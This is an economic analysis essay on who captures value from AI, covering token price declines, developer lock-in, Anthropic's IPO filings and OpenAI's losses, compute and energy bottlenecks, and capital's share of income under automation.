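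Estimates of how fast prices fall at constant quality vary widely. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given benchmark score and found that its price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. These figures track the lowest price available to a buyer who never needs a better model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead used the whole range of models on sale, combining 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores to estimate what a model of fixed ability would have cost each month. That price fell about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 59 per cent.

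Zhu found no fall over the first seven months of 2026. He also could not establish that the cost of completing a task had fallen, since a model with cheaper tokens may use more of them. However, his data stop in July, so they miss nearly all of the price war. They also exclude the discounts that large customers negotiate privately.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found a faster decline, of about 70 per cent a year, using weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of code. Both papers found that prices fall mainly because new models offer more for the same money. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model.

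The OpenRouter data also show that the typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and about 96 per cent within a year. Rivals' newer models take four fifths of the lost share. The model's revenue in dollars falls much less, because the market on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the know-how a developer carries into its next models loses value more slowly, at about 40 to 50 per cent a year (0.5 to 0.7 log points).

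That rate makes it possible to adapt Nordhaus's formula to AI, though only roughly. Suppose a developer at first kept half the value of its advances, seven times his average, and lost that advantage at 0.6 log points a year. With r still at 9 per cent, it would keep about 6.5 per cent of the total value. A concentrated industry could therefore keep three times the historical average share and still leave more than nine tenths of the value to others.

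Developers' costs are falling along with their prices, so lower prices don't prove that competition is reducing their margins. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power than its predecessor and that the price reflects this. But Phillips (2026) found in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that AI chip rental costs rose in 2026 while token prices fell, which suggests that at least part of the price cuts came out of developers' margins.

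Lower prices could still raise revenue if customers bought enough extra tokens. This is often called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Businesses that use Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, bought more tokens in August and September but spent no more on them. The heaviest users slowed their spending the most. Customers of Vercel, which routes requests to AI models, increased their total spending even as the price per token fell.

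### The windfall mirage

Graylin draws the strongest conclusion from falling prices. In June 2026 he argued that the first developer to reach AGI would get no windfall, because cheap models would do most of the world's work and the savings would go to the businesses using them and then to consumers. He compares leading models to supercars in an economy that runs on buses and mopeds. At the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.87 per million output tokens, against $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI now charges $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol, a move in the direction he predicted.

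He also points to Cisco, which made the equipment that carried internet traffic and briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its investors were right about the internet, but its shares fell by more than 85 per cent and did not regain their peak until December 2025. This is good evidence that investors can overpay for a company whose technology succeeds, but weaker evidence about who captures value, because Cisco's sales kept growing and its profits recovered.

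Graylin, Elisa Pereira and Erik Brynjolfsson studied 51 companies' AI projects and found a median productivity gain of 71 per cent where AI agents worked alone and asked people for help only when needed. Graylin says the company using the AI, not the developer, keeps this gain. That is probably true at 2026 prices, but a productivity figure is not evidence of how the two would divide the gain if the developer had more bargaining power.

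Graylin objects to Elon Musk's prediction that US output will rise tenfold within a decade, arguing that prices would collapse as production rose. But he confuses money with output. Economists remove price changes when they measure real growth, so the extra bread in his bakery example would still count. Lower prices would also leave consumers with money to spend on other things.

Graylin expects demand for AI to level off eventually, as energy use per person did in rich countries in the 1990s. That was more than a century after Jevons wrote about coal, and a similar delay would give investors a long time to profit. AI agents can also use tokens without anyone reading the result, so limited human attention may restrain demand less than he expects.

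### Selling more than a model

*Up the Stack* predicts that developers will escape the commodity trap by selling products and services that are harder to replace than AI models, which Graylin claims inspire no loyalty. ChatGPT already earns OpenAI more revenue than direct access to its models. Beyond chatbots and coding tools, developers are trying to sell business software, to send engineers to reorganise customers' work and, most ambitiously, to supply "digital workers" that join a company's teams. Anthropic launched an early version, Claude Tag, in June 2026.

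A digital worker would learn how a company operates, including much that nobody has written down. If the company could not transfer that knowledge to another provider, it would have what Narayanan and Kapur call "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired." In the earlier example, two equally good models each sold for their $1 running cost. If switching providers would cost the user the equivalent of $2 per task, the current provider can charge $3. If its model is also worth $3 more per task to the user than the rival's, it can charge $6.

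Customers can become dependent on a developer in other ways. They may sign contracts for several years, or lose the skill to do the work themselves. Some grow attached to a model's personality, and OpenAI had to bring back GPT-4o after users protested its removal. Where quality is hard to judge even after the work is done, as with legal advice, buyers may stay with a name they trust. A developer whose customers depend on it in these ways could charge for results instead of tokens, such as a fee for each complaint it resolves. That would bring its price closer to the wage it replaces, although the developer and its customers would argue about what counts as resolved.

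Lock-in was still weak in late 2026. Ramp's chief economist told Phillips that billions of dollars of business spending can move between providers in a month when a new model appears. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model loses half its share of programming work in nine weeks and half its share of role-play in seven months, but loses none of its share of translation. The buyers they studied chose a marketplace built for switching, so large companies with long contracts probably move more slowly.

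Several things could keep lock-in weak. Much of the data that would tie a customer to an AI developer sits in software from companies such as Salesforce and SAP. Microsoft and Google can add AI to products that businesses already buy, which makes it hard for OpenAI or Anthropic to charge separately. Before they sign, large customers can insist on the right to take their data elsewhere. An AI that can do most office work could also do much of what is needed to switch a company to another developer. And if developers expect to profit from captive customers later, they will offer discounts to win them now, which gives users some of that profit in advance.

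Some buyers may pay a high price for the best model even without lock-in. *Up the Stack* describes a prediction by Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, that people doing the most advanced work will pay for the leading developers' products and everyone else will use open models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive tasks, while closed developers may pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. If a better answer is worth $300 more to a drug company, the leading developer could earn a $300 margin on that task, provided it can charge the drug company more than it charges everyone else. But the premium may not last. In September 2026, OpenAI took 26 days to offer Astra's performance at a fifth of Astra's price.

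### Competition or regulation?

Mihir Kshirsagar, a Princeton lawyer, disputes the history behind the commodity argument. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, he accepts that railways, electricity companies and telecoms firms captured little of the value they made possible, but says this was largely because of rules and other limits on what they could do. By the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of US railway mileage, so competition alone was not protecting farmers. Regulators eventually required railways to charge reasonable rates, and state commissions capped electricity prices. A railway could not raise a farmer's rates on the grounds that his land had become more productive. It also knew little about his business and could not easily take up farming itself.

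None of these limits clearly applies to AI. No regulator caps the price of a token. A company that hosts a model can see which uses are growing and launch a competing product, as Microsoft and Google are well placed to do. Kshirsagar also expects less to survive a crash. Railway tracks and optical fibre lasted for decades and helped later businesses, whereas he estimates that AI chips remain useful for one to three years.

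Regulation does not explain every case. The United States stopped setting air fares in the late 1970s, and airlines still make very little profit. Telecoms prices crashed in 2001 because companies had laid far too much fibre. Regulation seems to have mattered most where customers had only one supplier, while competition mattered more where they had several. Developers selling access to similar models in 2026 are closer to airlines than to a railway with no competitors. A developer whose digital workers ran a customer's whole office would be closer to the railway, and at present no law would limit what it could charge. Kshirsagar sees open-weight models as the main counterweight and wants governments to support them, for instance by giving their developers public computing power.

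## What do the AI companies' finances show so far?

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the first company to do so whose main business is training leading AI models. The accounts it had to publish beforehand are the best evidence so far on who is making money from AI. Anthropic's sales are nearly seven times the cost of running its models, but it spends so much on developing new ones that it still made an operating loss. OpenAI, which is still private, loses far more.

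### Three measures of profit

People who disagree about whether AI is profitable are often using different measures. Gross margin on inference is the share of revenue left after a developer pays for the compute that runs its models. Profit over a model's life is the model's revenue minus the cost of developing and running it. Company profit is all revenue minus all costs in a given period, including the cost of models not yet on sale.

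Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model that earns $2 billion the next year, after running costs. That same year, the developer spends $4 billion on the model's successor. The first model makes a $1 billion profit, but the company loses $2 billion that year. *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for Epoch AI (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested their companies are in roughly this position. Investors can accept such losses if they expect sales to outgrow research spending eventually.

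### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144 to 47 per cent. Lower prices explain little of the slowdown. Anthropic said that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue, and without them growth would still have been only about 52 per cent.

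Anthropic's customers pay far more than it costs to serve them. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives first-half revenue of $16.28 billion and a cost of $2.4 billion for serving customers, a gross margin of about 85 per cent. Before the accounts came out, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, had estimated a second-quarter margin of about 44 per cent. The 85 per cent figure depends on how Anthropic divides its compute bill between serving customers and research, and research took another $9.7 billion.

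Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and had recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. If the short-notice compute had cost a third less, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion. The company prefers an adjusted operating margin that leaves out the donations and the shares it gives to staff, which was 15 per cent, down from 19 per cent.

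Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter is much less informative. The company had raised money by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When the shares rise in value, so do the notes, and the company has to record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. These charges made up $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss over the first nine months of the year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable, citing its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half.

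Anthropic's future bills are a better reason to worry. The company has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure over the next two decades. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments that the total excludes.

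Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it much less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. Kahn reports that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver. But Anthropic puts its net revenue retention at about 900 per cent, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. If they stopped spending, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers much of the money it has promised them.

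### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, up almost 50 per cent from the second, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, attributes these figures to press reports based on documents and people familiar with the results. The company spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, down from $2.50 in the second quarter. New models, a push into AI agents and aggressive price cuts helped sales grow.

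Anthropic's revenue includes sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales, so the gap in their revenue is probably smaller than it looks. This accounting difference cannot explain the gap in profit. On their own adjusted measures, Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion and OpenAI lost more than four times as much, so together they lost about $8 billion on $27 billion of revenue.

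Free users account for some of the difference. OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users, according to reporting that Sevilla and colleagues cite. Its gross margin that year was about 33 per cent, but would have been about 66 per cent without free users. Advertising might eventually pay for the inference they use. Sevilla and colleagues thought it could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) notes that by August 2026 OpenAI's advertising business was on course for $1 billion.

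### Whether GPT-5 paid for itself

Sevilla and colleagues tried to measure the profit on a single model. OpenAI does not publish revenue by model, so they counted everything it sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. They estimated revenue from OpenAI's reported monthly sales. To estimate inference costs, they assumed that this period accounted for the same share of the year's compute bill as of the year's revenue. They also assumed that 40 per cent of staff costs went on running products and the rest on research. In March 2026, after hearing from people familiar with the figures, they raised their estimate of inference costs and lowered their estimate of marketing costs.

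| GPT-5's four months as flagship | Estimate, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Inference compute | 4 |
| Staff | 1 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administration | 0.2 |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | 5 |

OpenAI's gross margin was about 30 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 25 to 45 per cent. The company roughly broke even after staff, marketing and office costs but before research spending. It also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under a separate agreement, which probably pushed it into a loss.

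Even the gross profit of $2 billion was less than the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research in the four months before GPT-5's release. At that rate of profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to recover the money, but OpenAI replaced it after four. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. The paper therefore compares a leading model to infrastructure that wears out very quickly.

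Counting four months of research is somewhat arbitrary, as they acknowledge. Some of GPT-5's development happened earlier, and some of the $5 billion will have helped develop its successors. The result also covers only one company in 2025. Anthropic's gross profit in the first half of 2026 was about $13.9 billion, more than the $9.7 billion it spent on research compute in that period. It probably spent less on research compute in the previous six months, when it was much smaller, so its models of early 2026 may well have passed the test that GPT-5 failed. With monthly margins this high, a model's short commercial life matters less.

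### Where a dollar of revenue goes

For every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent just under 15 cents on compute to serve customers, about 60 cents on compute for research and about 30 cents on everything else, including staff, which left it 4 cents short. Roughly 74 cents therefore went on compute, most of it to cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI depended even more heavily on one supplier in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a leaked audited statement in which OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it earned in revenue.

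Cloud providers spend much of this money on equipment. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), an essay for SemiAnalysis, estimated in May that a specialised cloud company renting out Nvidia's GB300 systems would earn a return of 15.6 per cent a year over five years. That is a good return, but not one that suggests a monopoly. Nvidia does better, with a gross margin of around 75 per cent on its systems. If a cloud company spent 50 of Anthropic's 74 cents on Nvidia equipment, Nvidia would keep about 37 cents before paying for its own research and staff, and about 13 cents would go to the companies that make and assemble the parts. Amazon and Google avoid some of Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips, which Anthropic also uses.

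Memory makers have gained from a shortage. Nishball and colleagues report that memory prices rose sixfold in the year to May 2026, and production costs probably rose far less. TSMC, by contrast, had kept its prices fairly stable even though customers were competing for its capacity. According to State of the Future's *The House/Fab Always Wins*, TSMC was raising prices by June, and its newest production process was sold out for the year.

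Power suppliers receive little of the money. One of Nvidia's new Rubin chips draws about 2.3 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 18 cents of electricity an hour, while Nishball and colleagues expected the chip to rent for about $4.90 an hour. Cooling and networking add to the bill, but on these figures only about 3 of the 74 cents would pay for the chips' electricity. Shares in Vistra, an American power company, still rose 265 per cent in 2024, because investors thought electricity would limit how many data centres anyone could build. Current finances don't show whether suppliers of scarce inputs can gain a larger share of the dollar in the long run.

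### Has profit moved to the developers?

Nishball and colleagues argued in May 2026 that infrastructure companies had captured all the value in AI from 2023 to 2025, but that "the AI labs are capturing all the value now." They estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38 per cent to over 70 per cent in a few months, while its annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) had grown from $9 billion to more than $44 billion. Later in the essay they qualified this claim, naming cloud companies and memory makers as winners too.

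Their explanation begins with AI agents, which made each token more useful to businesses just as tokens became much cheaper to produce. A well-configured GB300 system produces about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the older H100 but costs only about 70 per cent more to own and run, so each token costs about nine tenths less. Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds in November 2025 and still increase its margin. Nishball and colleagues expected margins to keep rising because open-weight models were noticeably worse at real office work and no developer had enough compute to serve the whole market, a condition for Bertrand's price war.

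They were right about the margin on inference. The 85 per cent margin in Anthropic's accounts is higher than their estimate and nearly double PitchBook's. It is also evidence against Garicano and Saa-Requejo's expectation that developers will miss out on the gains because customers can switch instantly. Customers who could get equally good results elsewhere would not pay nearly seven times what it costs to serve them.

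But Anthropic did not keep the profit. The shortage that let it charge high prices also forced it to rent $5.0 billion of expensive compute in a single quarter, and its adjusted operating margin fell. Nishball and colleagues had partly expected this, since they thought Nvidia could raise its server prices by about 40 per cent and still find buyers. OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with their claim. OpenAI loses more than a dollar on every dollar of sales, so it is passing value on to its users and suppliers, whatever its margin on inference. By late 2026 one developer had a very profitable product, but the companies selling compute were still collecting most of the money.

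### What a share price can tell us

Anthropic sold shares in its initial public offering at $83 each on 18 November, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that the sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and raised about $79 billion for the company. Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares, so some of Anthropic's suppliers will share in any profits it makes. The sale made billionaires of its seven founders and many early investors and employees. They have gained from AI whether or not Anthropic earns what its new shareholders expect.

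Those shareholders bought a claim on profits but very little control. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial interest generally chooses a majority of the directors.

A share is worth what investors expect it to pay them, discounted because the money comes later. Suppose investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, expect nothing for five years, and after that expect to receive profits that grow by 3 per cent a year forever. The profit they must expect in the sixth year is then

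profit = value today × 1.10⁵ × (0.10 − 0.03)

For a value of $1.5 trillion, this comes to about $169 billion in profit. If Anthropic kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need revenue of about $676 billion, ten times the current rate. In a more detailed analysis, PitchBook similarly found that an earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40 to 50 per cent.

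A profit of $169 billion is huge for a company but small for one about to take over the world's work, since it is less than 0.6 per cent of what employers now pay white-collar workers. The price is therefore compatible with a future in which Anthropic becomes a company like Microsoft and users keep nearly all of the benefit.

Anthropic's valuation could reflect a one-in-ten chance that the company will be worth $15 trillion in today's money and a nine-in-ten chance that it will be worth nothing. A share price reflects an average over possible futures, so it does not show how likely the extreme ones are. It also leaves out futures in which shares stop paying, for instance because a government has taken over the company. An investor who was certain of such a takeover would have no reason to buy, however powerful she expected the technology to become.

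Faster economic growth could lower Anthropic's price. If AI made the whole economy grow much faster, investors would have other good uses for their money and might demand a return of 20 per cent a year from Anthropic. The same profit forecast would then be worth only about $400 billion today. Profits might also grow faster, so the net effect is unclear. The buyers in November set the price by trading about 5 per cent of the company, so it mainly reflects the views of the people keenest to own it.

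### Which future results would settle the argument

Rising revenue will not settle the dispute, because both sides expect people to buy a great deal of AI. Margins after the compute shortage ends would be much better evidence. If rivals have spare chips and Anthropic still keeps 85 cents of each dollar after running costs, its customers must value something they cannot get elsewhere, as the developer-dominance view predicts. If its margin falls towards the low levels typical of airlines, the shortage was keeping it high. The accounts for the last quarter of 2026 will offer an early hint, because they will be the first to cover a full quarter since OpenAI launched its much cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of September.

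The other figure to watch is the share of gross profit that developers spend on research compute, which was about 70 per cent at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. A dominant developer could reduce that share and stay ahead. But if every developer that cuts back loses its customers within months, as OpenAI's flagship lost its lead in 2025, developers will keep spending their high inference margins on the next model, and that money will go to the suppliers of compute.

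Contracts would show whether customers are becoming dependent. Anthropic already offers businesses cheaper tokens if they commit to a minimum spend over several years. Customers who sign only for a large discount still have bargaining power, but those who renew at full price after a rival has released a better model probably cannot leave. If rising chip and memory prices absorbed the developers' margins, that would count against both the view that developers keep the money and the view that users do, because it would be going to the owners of scarce equipment.

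## If AI makes thinking cheap, who owns what stays scarce?

Almost everything people buy takes both thinking and physical inputs to produce. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, with $60 going to design, planning and paperwork and $40 to energy, materials and land. Every unit needs the same amount of each input. If AI makes the thinking 99 per cent cheaper, that part of the cost falls to $0.60 and the total to $40.60. Physical inputs then make up over 98 per cent of the cost, and making the thinking free would save only another 60 cents.

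The owners of the physical inputs still receive $40 per unit, so a larger share alone does not make them richer. They gain when customers want more of the product than the available inputs can make. Suppose nobody can add energy, materials or land for a few years, so output stays the same. Customers will still pay $100 per unit for that quantity, so producers bid against each other until the inputs for one unit cost $99.40. The input owners then collect the whole saving as rent, leaving none for customers or AI developers. Once suppliers can add capacity at the old cost, the product's price falls to $40.60 and customers get the saving instead.

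If the price of thinking falls from $60 to 60 cents per unit, its sellers must supply 100 times as much to earn what they did before. That assumes competition has pushed the price down to cost. A developer without rivals would also own a bottleneck, and would split the $59.40 saving with the owners of the physical inputs according to their bargaining power.

### When AI can replace the other inputs

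Producers can often use more thinking to save on physical inputs. Better engineering makes a bridge lighter, and better routing saves a delivery company fuel. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. In an example from *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026), if wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2.

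In the $100 example, thinking becomes 100 times cheaper, so

spending on thinking / spending on physical inputs = (60 / 40) × 100^(σ − 1)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

| Elasticity | New cost of the product | Share spent on thinking | Share spent on physical inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | $40.60 | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | $21.20 | 13% | 87% |
| 1 | $6.30 | 60% | 40% |
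| 1.25 | $3.60 | 83% | 17% |
| 2 | $1.70 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is below 1, they are complements, and the one that gets cheaper loses its share of spending. When it is above 1, they are substitutes, and producers buy so much more of the cheaper input that its share rises. The bottleneck argument, that income will shift to the owners of scarce inputs, therefore fails if AI is good enough at finding ways around shortages of energy and materials.

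Nobody has a reliable estimate of this elasticity for advanced AI, and it surely differs between products. A software company needs few physical inputs, while smelting aluminium takes a minimum amount of energy however well the smelter is designed. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, point out that firms need time to reorganise before they can replace workers with AI, so income shares measured today probably understate the eventual response.

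### How long could each shortage last?

A new factory for advanced chips takes several years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Such factories also need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the kind required for the most advanced chips, and it ships a few dozen a year. The owners of existing factories could therefore earn extra profit from the shortage for perhaps three to five years after a jump in demand, and for longer if demand keeps outrunning construction. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviewed the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell in June 2026, noted that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although much better chips had since come out.

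Earlier chip shortages ended in gluts. Memory makers lost billions of dollars in 2023, three years before the shortage that has made them profitable. Computing has also become less of a bottleneck over the decades. In the interview, Patel cites the economist Chad Jones, who found that computing's share of the economy had been falling even as the number of transistors grew more than a trillionfold. AI could reverse that trend if people keep finding valuable new uses for chips. ASML's advantage may outlast any shortage, because a competitor would need its know-how as well as a factory.

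Electricity supply can grow quickly where a developer already has a site and a grid connection, because a solar farm can often be built there within a year or two. But new gas turbines and large transformers can take several years to arrive, and a long transmission line can take a decade, mostly because of permits and disputes over its route. A site that already has a large grid connection could therefore earn rent for five to ten years.

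That rent could be high, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. If power cost ten times as much, the operator of an Nvidia chip that rents for about $4.90 an hour would pay only $1.62 more an hour. But operators can install their own generators, so the owner of a well-connected site cannot charge much more than those generators would cost.

New mines are slower still, often taking more than fifteen years from discovery to first output. Existing mines can expand sooner, and manufacturers can recycle or switch metals. The supply of land is fixed but large. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), calculate that the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5 per cent of world income, far less than in the distant past. Landowners could collect rent indefinitely,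 but it will probably stay a small part of total income until robot factories and solar panels cover much of the planet. At that point, Trammell and Patel presume, nearly all income would go to the owners of natural resources.

Data is unlike the other candidates because anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost. It stays scarce only when its owner keeps it secret, when the law forbids copying, or when collecting more takes a long time. AI systems can generate their own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so rents on that kind of data may disappear within months. They can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. Hospitals, drug companies and manufacturers could therefore keep earning money from records that take years to collect, for as long as they control access. Some of the rent would go to AI developers,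 because a small number of firms make most of the world's investment in leading models and proprietary training data, according to Bontadini and colleagues.

### Work that people want done by people

In the model of Imas and colleagues, cheap AI copies erode the premium that scarce human skill earns, except where customers want a human being. To those customers, an AI therapist or violinist is a different product. The human population responds very slowly to wages, so the premium for human work in these cases could last as long as the preference does.

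The economist William Baumol explained how work that never becomes more productive can take a growing share of spending. Suppose a barber gives ten haircuts a day, a factory worker makes ten stools, and both earn $200. A haircut and a stool each cost $20. Machines then allow the factory worker to make 100 stools a day, and the price of a stool falls to $2. The barber still gives ten haircuts, but has to earn about $200 or he will leave for the factory. A haircut now costs as much as ten stools. If people go on buying one haircut for every stool, haircuts rise from half of their spending to 91 per cent. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, although the customers are better off.

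In *What will be scarce?*, Imas thinks a similar shift will create jobs in what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts. He bases this more on rising incomes than on Baumol's mechanism. About 40 per cent of American workers worked in farming in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, because people who could afford enough food spent their extra money on other things. Imas cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices.

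In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Making a print one of a kind raised its value by 44 per cent if a human had made it, but by only 21 per cent if AI had. This is evidence that buyers treat AI work as replaceable, though their taste for exclusive art may be a poor guide to what people would pay for a human insurance agent. Imas predicts only that labour's share of total income will not fall to zero, not that it will stay at its present level.

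Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by Trammell, examines how far this could go. It begins with a person whose satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1. Even so, if L stays at 1, the share of spending that goes to human work rises from 9 per cent when K is 1 to 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. Once people have plenty of machine-made goods, another one is worth very little to them.

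Trammell doubts that people will end up spending nearly all their money on human services, because machines would make new kinds of goods as well as more of the existing ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, unable to foresee cars and smartphones, could have wrongly predicted that people would run out of uses for horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all their money on singers. Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent as other companies introduced new drinks, even though its maker controlled the supply. Human services also take up the customer's time, so if machine-made entertainment becomes extraordinary, people might turn down even a free concert because they would rather be doing something else.

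The preference for work done by people would have to spread well beyond the arts to support most workers. Trammell notes that wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 per cent of gross domestic product. Imas's list covers far more jobs, but nobody has measured how much patients or parents would pay for a human once a machine could do the job equally well.

### Would capital take nearly everything?

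Chips, power stations and robots are capital, and their owners need not be involved in training AI models. Trammell and Patel argue that these owners would eventually receive nearly all income under full automation, which they define as machines being able to make every good or a close substitute for it.

Trammell and Patel accept that, in the past, building up capital has tended to lower its return and raise wages, because a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. They compare owners of capital to owners of desert oases who keep digging wells until the desert becomes a swamp. The owners have far more water to sell, but its price has fallen even further, and the gains have gone to everyone who drinks it. Capital's share of income in rich countries has long stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which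 found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

If robots could do all human work, including physical work, extra machines would stay useful without more workers, so capital's share of income could rise towards 100 per cent. Wages could still rise. If output grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60 to 3 per cent, workers would earn five times as much in total. But scarce land or energy could push wages down, because people and machines would compete for the same limited supply.

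Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, had already studied the conditions for such an outcome. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective each year and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Growth speeds up, but capital's share of income rises slowly, because at that elasticity each 1 per cent increase in effective capital per worker raises the ratio of capital's income to labour's by only about 0.2 per cent. Capital's share would take about 137 years to go from 40 to 90 per cent if nobody built extra machines, and less time with investment.

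Nordhaus then tested six predictions of what would happen if the economy were on this path, and four failed. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, productivity growth should have been accelerating but was slowing, and Nordhaus concluded that the turning point would not come before 2100. He first circulated the paper in 2015, so the tests are much better evidence about computers in general than about the AI systems of 2026.

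If capital did take nearly everything, the concentration of shareholding would matter a great deal. According to Trammell and Patel, the poorest half of American households own only 1 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold. About half of their wealth is in property, mostly their own homes, which are of no use for making robots. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have pointed out that poor countries would also lose a way of catching up. These countries have grown quickly by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, but that would no longer help much if machines could do the work anywhere.

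Albrecht finds a rising capital share plausible but thinks a share of 100 per cent requires extreme assumptions. Either people would have to be worthless at every task, or capital would have to keep accumulating forever without its return falling below what savers demand. He suggests savers want 3 to 5 per cent a year on top of depreciation. If a chip loses 30 per cent of its value each year, it has to earn about 35 per cent of its purchase price annually to be worth buying. Faster progress makes old chips obsolete sooner, which raises the return a chip must earn. Capital's share might therefore settle at 50, 60 or 70 per cent.

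Limited land supports his case better than obsolescence does. A chip becomes obsolete because the same money buys a better one, so total computing power can keep growing even if investors replace their machines every year. Land does not improve this way. But if a land shortage halts the growth of capital, much of the income will go to landowners, which will hardly help workers.

Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) quotes two thought experiments from the economist Garett Jones in which capital's share could fall to zero. If people always want human work alongside machine work, an enormous amount of capital would make labour the scarce input and leave capital with almost nothing. If AI can replace people completely, capital might become so plentiful that it was free, like air. The second case is hard to reconcile with Albrecht's point that savers would stop paying for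 new machines long before the return reached zero.

### Who receives the income if governments do nothing?

The September 2026 model of Growiec and colleagues separates physical capital from AI software, which are usually lumped together in this debate. Production in the model needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and thinking to direct it. The two are complements, as in the $100 example. The thinking can come from humans or AI software, and the scenarios differ in how well the software can replace humans.

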